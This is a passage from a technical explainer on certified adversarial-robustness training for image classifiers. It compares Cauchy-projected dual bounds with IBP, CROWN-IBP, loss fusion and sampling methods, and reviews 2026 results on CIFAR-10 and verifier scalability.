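| IBP-R | De Palma and colleagues | 78.2% | 62.0% |

COLT outperforms the projected dual bound because it uses a different training objective and a stronger verifier, so its advantage is not evidence about the projection. MAAR adds a penalty for changes in the output probabilities around images that the network misclassifies. Xu and colleagues' table puts MAAR 4.2 points ahead of COLT, but they give COLT's certified accuracy as 59.6% elsewhere, and MAAR leads the rewritten version of COLT by only 0.9 points.

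De Palma and colleagues rewrote COLT in JAX, a numerical computing library, which made it 5.7 times as fast at this radius. Medians are slow in JAX, so they used the geometric mean of the absolute dot products instead. They also clipped extreme Cauchy samples for numerical stability. Accuracy stayed about the same, and they attribute the higher certified accuracy to their better verifier.

Clipping can bias the estimates severely, because rare huge values help make a sum of Cauchy numbers grow with the ℓ1 norm. If a unit gives equal weight to all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image and the program clips the samples at ±100, the dot products are nearly Gaussian, and their geometric mean is typically only about 11% of the true norm. Clipping would do little harm with a much higher limit, or with the same limit if the unit depended on only a few coordinates. De Palma and colleagues don't state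 their limit, but the unchanged accuracy suggests that clipping did not seriously harm training.

De Palma and colleagues' own method, IBP-R, uses no random vectors. It runs attacks within a region larger than the one to be certified, and computes the penalty on crossing units from plain intervals passed from layer to layer. At 2/255 it matched the rewritten COLT in less than a third of the training time. At 8/255 its certified accuracy was 27.9%, against COLT's 28.7%. IBP-R also trains all the layers at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, but it does show that a network can reach the same certified accuracy without the tighter zonotope bounds that the Cauchy vectors estimate. Neither De Palma and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues trained COLT with exact zonotope bounds, which would have directly measured how much accuracy the projection loses.

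The most recent of these uses was in 2022. Training with the dual bound was still used for comparison after that, and in 2023 *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* included it among four certified training methods on CIFAR-10. The published code has had little recent activity. In a November 2025 copy of the list of user reports on Ecosyste.ms, the newest report was almost two years old and the one before it almost four.

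## Other ways to avoid the quadratic cost

Most alternatives to random projections keep the dual bound's norms and change how the program computes the activation bounds, which accounts for most of the computation in the exact method. Others compute the dual bound for fewer images or restrict the kind of network.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes only an interval for each unit from layer to layer, the scheme that Wong and Kolter had found far too loose on a random network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned it into a training method. If the intervals entering a layer have centres m and half-widths w, the intervals leaving it have

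centres Wm + b and half-widths |W|w,

where |W| contains the absolute value of each weight. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. An image needs two vectors, one for the centres and one for the half-widths, however large the image or the network.

IBP avoids a pass per input coordinate by taking the absolute values of each weight matrix before multiplying the matrices, so it misses cancellations between layers. If both hidden units of the two-input network were always on, the output would be (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.7 = 0.7 − 2x₂, with a half-width of 2ε. IBP would instead give the output a half-width of 4ε, because it gives each hidden unit a half-width of 2ε and adds them. In the original example, where both units cross, IBP gives the output the interval [0, 1.2], compared with [0.0625, 1.0375] from the dual bound and a true range of [0.1, 0.9]. IBP narrowly fails to certify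 this input, but its intervals, unlike projected ones, are always valid.

Gowal and colleagues concede that the bound can be weak for networks in general, but they found that training with a suitable loss and a gradually increasing radius adapts the network until the bound is tight. After this adaptation, IBP can give a much tighter bound than the fixed-slope dual method. For a small MNIST network trained with IBP, Zhang and colleagues report a robust error at radius 0.3 of 10.68% using IBP and 97.77% using the fixed-slope dual bound.

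The supposedly tighter fixed-slope relaxation can give a looser bound than IBP because its lower line passes below zero. For a unit with activation bounds [−0.9, 0.1], the line has a slope of 0.1, so the relaxation allows outputs down to −0.09, while IBP uses the fact that a ReLU never outputs less than 0. The full linear program includes that constraint and is never looser than IBP.

### Linear bounds only at the last layer

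Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP uses IBP to bound the hidden layers' activations, then propagates linear bounds backwards from the margins. With K classes, this takes K − 1 backward vectors, which give the norms for the margins exactly. However, the IBP bounds on the hidden layers are loose, so more units have intervals that cross zero, and those units' triangle relaxations are larger.

The backward run follows CROWN, a method related to the dual network. CROWN sets the slope of each crossing unit's lower line to 1 if u is greater than |ℓ| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area of the relaxation. In the two-input example this gives a bound of 0.05, better than IBP's 0 but slightly worse than the fixed slope's 0.0625. On the trained networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN gave lower robust errors than the fixed slope at every radius.

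Training uses a weighted average of the IBP and CROWN-IBP margins. For most radii, the weight moves from CROWN-IBP to IBP as the radius grows, so the tighter CROWN-IBP bound stabilises the early epochs and the final epochs use only IBP.

Zhang and colleagues also timed the projected dual bound with 50 Cauchy vectors. On one graphics card, it took 2 to 44 times as long as CROWN-IBP. For the MNIST network with the largest difference, training took 17 minutes with IBP, one hour with CROWN-IBP and almost 45 hours with projections. The projected method was slower partly because it needed smaller minibatches to fit in memory, and partly because CROWN-IBP skips the backward run once its weight reaches zero.

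They conclude that projections alone cannot scale purely linear methods to larger data sets, but add that projections could also speed up the backward pass of CROWN-IBP. The speedup would be small with ten classes. It could be useful with hundreds, but only if the backward pass used the fixed slope.

### Removing the dependence on the number of classes

Xu, Shi and colleagues, who are not the group that extended COLT, removed the factor K in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Their software, auto_LiRPA, derives linear bounds automatically for any network built from supported operations and includes a technique called loss fusion.

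Let gᵢ be the margin of the true class over class i. The cross-entropy loss is ln S, where

S = 1 + Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ).

Loss fusion treats S as the network's output and bounds it from above. The exponential is convex, so over a known interval for gᵢ it lies below the line joining its values at the two ends. Adding these lines gives one weighted combination of the margins, which a single backward vector bounds. The fused loss can also be tighter, because separate margins may reach their minima at different perturbations, while the combination uses one perturbation for all of them. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused loss never exceeds the loss computed directly from the intervals used for the lines.

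Loss fusion does not produce a separate bound for each class. A bound on S certifies an image only if the bound is below 2, which ensures that every exp(−gᵢ) is below 1. The lack of separate bounds matters little in training, where only the loss is needed.

For a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 33 with loss fusion and 56 with separate margins. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, separate margins ran out of memory for every architecture, while loss fusion took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. Xu and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000-class ImageNet, with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Training at this scale was possible, but the network's robust error at radius 1/255 was 91.27%, which made it of little practical use.

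### Bounding only some of the images

In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) keep a tight bound but compute it only for a random subset of the training images. In one setting, they sample 1,000 of 50,000 images per epoch, one from each minibatch of 50. All the images contribute to the ordinary loss, and the sampled ones also contribute to a robust loss. An adjustable weight balances the two losses.

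Computing the bound for only a 2% sample of the images in each epoch reduces that work to 2%. Each sampled image still needs its full set of vectors, so the work grows with image size and network width as before. Leaving out the other 98% also adds sampling noise to the gradient. Wang and colleagues found that the robust losses of 1,000 sampled CIFAR-10 images had nearly the same distribution as those of the whole training set. They report training up to 14 times as fast as with Wong and colleagues' method, using a tenth of the memory on average.

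The table compares the work per training image, counted in multiplications of a vector by a layer's weights. L is the number of layers including the input, m the number of input coordinates, and q the number of crossing units. The last column is for the small MNIST network with L = 5, K = 10, m = 784 and the measured q = 121.

| Method | Multiplications per image | Small MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
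| Ordinary evaluation | L − 1 | 4 |
| Exact dual bound | at most (L − 1)(m + q) | at most 3,620 |
| Projected bound, r = 50 | rL(L − 1)/2 + (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 | 506 |
| IBP | 2(L − 1) | 8 |
| CROWN-IBP | (K + 1)(L − 1) | 44 |
| Loss fusion | about 3(L − 1) | about 12 |
| Exact bound on 2% of images | L − 1 plus 2% of the exact bound | at most 76 |

Even with r = 10, the projected bound needs 106 multiplications, more than any of the alternatives. On large photographs, sampling images would become slower than projecting, but IBP, CROWN-IBP and loss fusion need fewer multiplications than projecting at any image size.

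### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with a tighter bound did not always give lower robust error, although a tighter bound should penalise a network less for perturbations that cannot happen. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and MNIST at 0.3, CROWN-IBP finished training on plain intervals, which are looser than the linear bound. Its robust error was 66.94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.22% for the best single network trained with projected dual bounds, and 7.02% on MNIST, compared with 43.10%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where CROWN-IBP kept the linear bound throughout, the two methods were almost equal, at 46.03% and 46.11%.

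Like Wong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the dual bound regularises the network too strongly. They tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer of an MNIST network as the radius rose from 0 to 0.3. With the projected dual bound, the weights did not grow and began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, when the robust error also started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error rose much less.

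The same kind of regularization is useful at small radii. At radius 0.1, one MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP had a robust error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. Adding an explicit ℓ1 penalty on the weights lowered the test error to 3.60%, about the same as the 3.67% that Wong and colleagues reached without such a penalty.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) compared a range of relaxations and identified two properties besides tightness that affect training. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights should not make the bound jump. The other is sensitivity, which *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes as a proxy for the number of local minima in the loss. Changes that improved one property often made another worse.

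CROWN's lower slope can change discontinuously. When a unit's interval changes from [−0.5, 0.49] to [−0.5, 0.51], this slope jumps from 0 to 1. The fixed slope u/(u − ℓ) moves only from 0.495 to 0.505, so such jumps can't explain the dual bound's poor results at large radii. The loss's sensitivity to the weights is a more plausible cause. Unlike IBP, which uses no slopes, the dual bound computes each slope as a ratio of activation bounds that already depend on the slopes from earlier layers, so its loss depends on the weights in a complicated way.

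A closer approximation to the dual bound therefore helps training less than its tightness suggests. On the small MNIST network at radius 0.1, replacing 50 random vectors with exact norms lowered robust error by half a percentage point. At radius 8/255, replacing the projected dual bound with CROWN-IBP lowered robust error by 11 percentage points, although the networks and training schedules also differed.

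Looser bounds do not always give better training results, though. Xu and colleagues found that linear bounds at the last layer beat plain IBP on all four architectures they trained on CIFAR-10. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* attributes the difficulty of training with tight relaxations to optimisation, and smooths the loss to make such training possible. If such methods become practical for large networks, accurate estimates of tight bounds could become useful again.

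### Certified accuracy in 2026

The leading methods for ReLU networks now train on losses that are not valid bounds on the worst-case loss. They combine an attack, which underestimates that loss, with IBP, which overestimates it. Like Wong and colleagues' median, these losses are used only for training. An independent verifier then certifies the finished network.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks. Its method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network on adversarial examples. A second network with the same architecture then learns to give each attacked image the probabilities the teacher gives the clean version. An IBP term in the loss makes this second network certifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses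 a similar method, CC-Dist, in which the second network learns to match the teacher's last hidden layer.

The table gives errors on CIFAR-10. The figures for IBP, SortNet, CC-Dist and AD-CERT come from Melis and colleagues.

| Training method | Robust error, 2/255 | Standard error, 2/255 | Robust error, 8/255 | Standard error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected dual bound, residual network | 46.11% | 31.72% | 78.22% | 71.33% |
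| CROWN-IBP | 46.03% | 28.48% | 66.94% | 54.02% |
| IBP, recent training | 44.01% | 32.51% | 64.72% | 51.49% |
| SortNet | 43.06% | 32.28% | 59.61% | 45.16% |
| CC-Dist | 35.40% | 18.45% | 64.48% | 44.87% |
| AD-CERT | 34.92% | 20.79% | 64.16% | 46.31% |

At 8/255, AD-CERT's robust error is 14 points lower than the projected dual bound's, but plain IBP with modern training accounts for 13.5 of those points. At 2/255, IBP accounts for only 2 of the 11 points gained, and most of the rest came after researchers began combining IBP with attacks. Better verifiers contributed to both gains.

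AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is small. In De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist, the mean certified accuracy at 8/255 had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50 points, wider than the 0.32-point gap between the two methods. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher at 2/255, its robust error was 40.20% instead of 35.40%, so the choice of teacher may matter more than the difference between the methods.

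SortNet has the lowest robust error at 8/255 and avoids the quadratic cost. It is a 1-Lipschitz network rather than a ReLU network, designed so that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. A margin greater than 2ε therefore certifies robustness, and computing the margin takes one ordinary evaluation. The restriction on the architecture is a disadvantage at 2/255, where SortNet's robust error is 8 points above AD-CERT's. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, and notes that Lipschitz networks also benefit from additional generated training images.

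### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers based on linear bounds can process networks with millions of neurons, as Chiu and colleagues reported, but they do not necessarily certify those networks. Melis and colleagues, and De Palma, use branch-and-bound verifiers to evaluate CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network. De Palma allows up to 600 seconds per image. The largest images in that work are 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, each with 12,288 input coordinates. CC-Dist certified 14.12% of them at radius 1/255.

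Training affects these results at least as much as size. De Palma's teacher and student networks have the same architecture, but the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. Simpler bounds can still certify larger networks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains and certifies a standard-width ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP in auto_LiRPA.

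### Randomness in other certification methods

Randomized smoothing also uses random numbers, but it certifies a smoothed classifier built from the network instead of the network itself. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and outputs the class the network chooses most often. If that class has probability at least p > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The method estimates p by sampling.

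The *Canaries* paper uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 to estimate p, with a failure probability of 0.001. Each image therefore takes 10,100 ordinary evaluations, whatever its size, and the method needs no activation bounds. But the guarantee is weak for ℓ∞ perturbations. Even if all 10,000 copies are classified the same way, the ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.80. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside that ℓ2 ball has a radius of 0.80/√3,072, or about 3.7/255, on CIFAR-10, and about 0.5/255 on a photograph with 150,528 coordinates. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which tests smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, also describes the certifiable ℓ∞ radii as inherently small.

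No verifier or certified training method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use random sketches such as Cauchy projections. IBP doesn't require estimating the norm of a long vector, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN don't use the fixed slope that projections need. Recent probabilistic verification methods sample inputs instead. For example, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) combines sampling with a method inspired by random forests to approximate the set of inputs that lead to a given output, with high-confidence guarantees.
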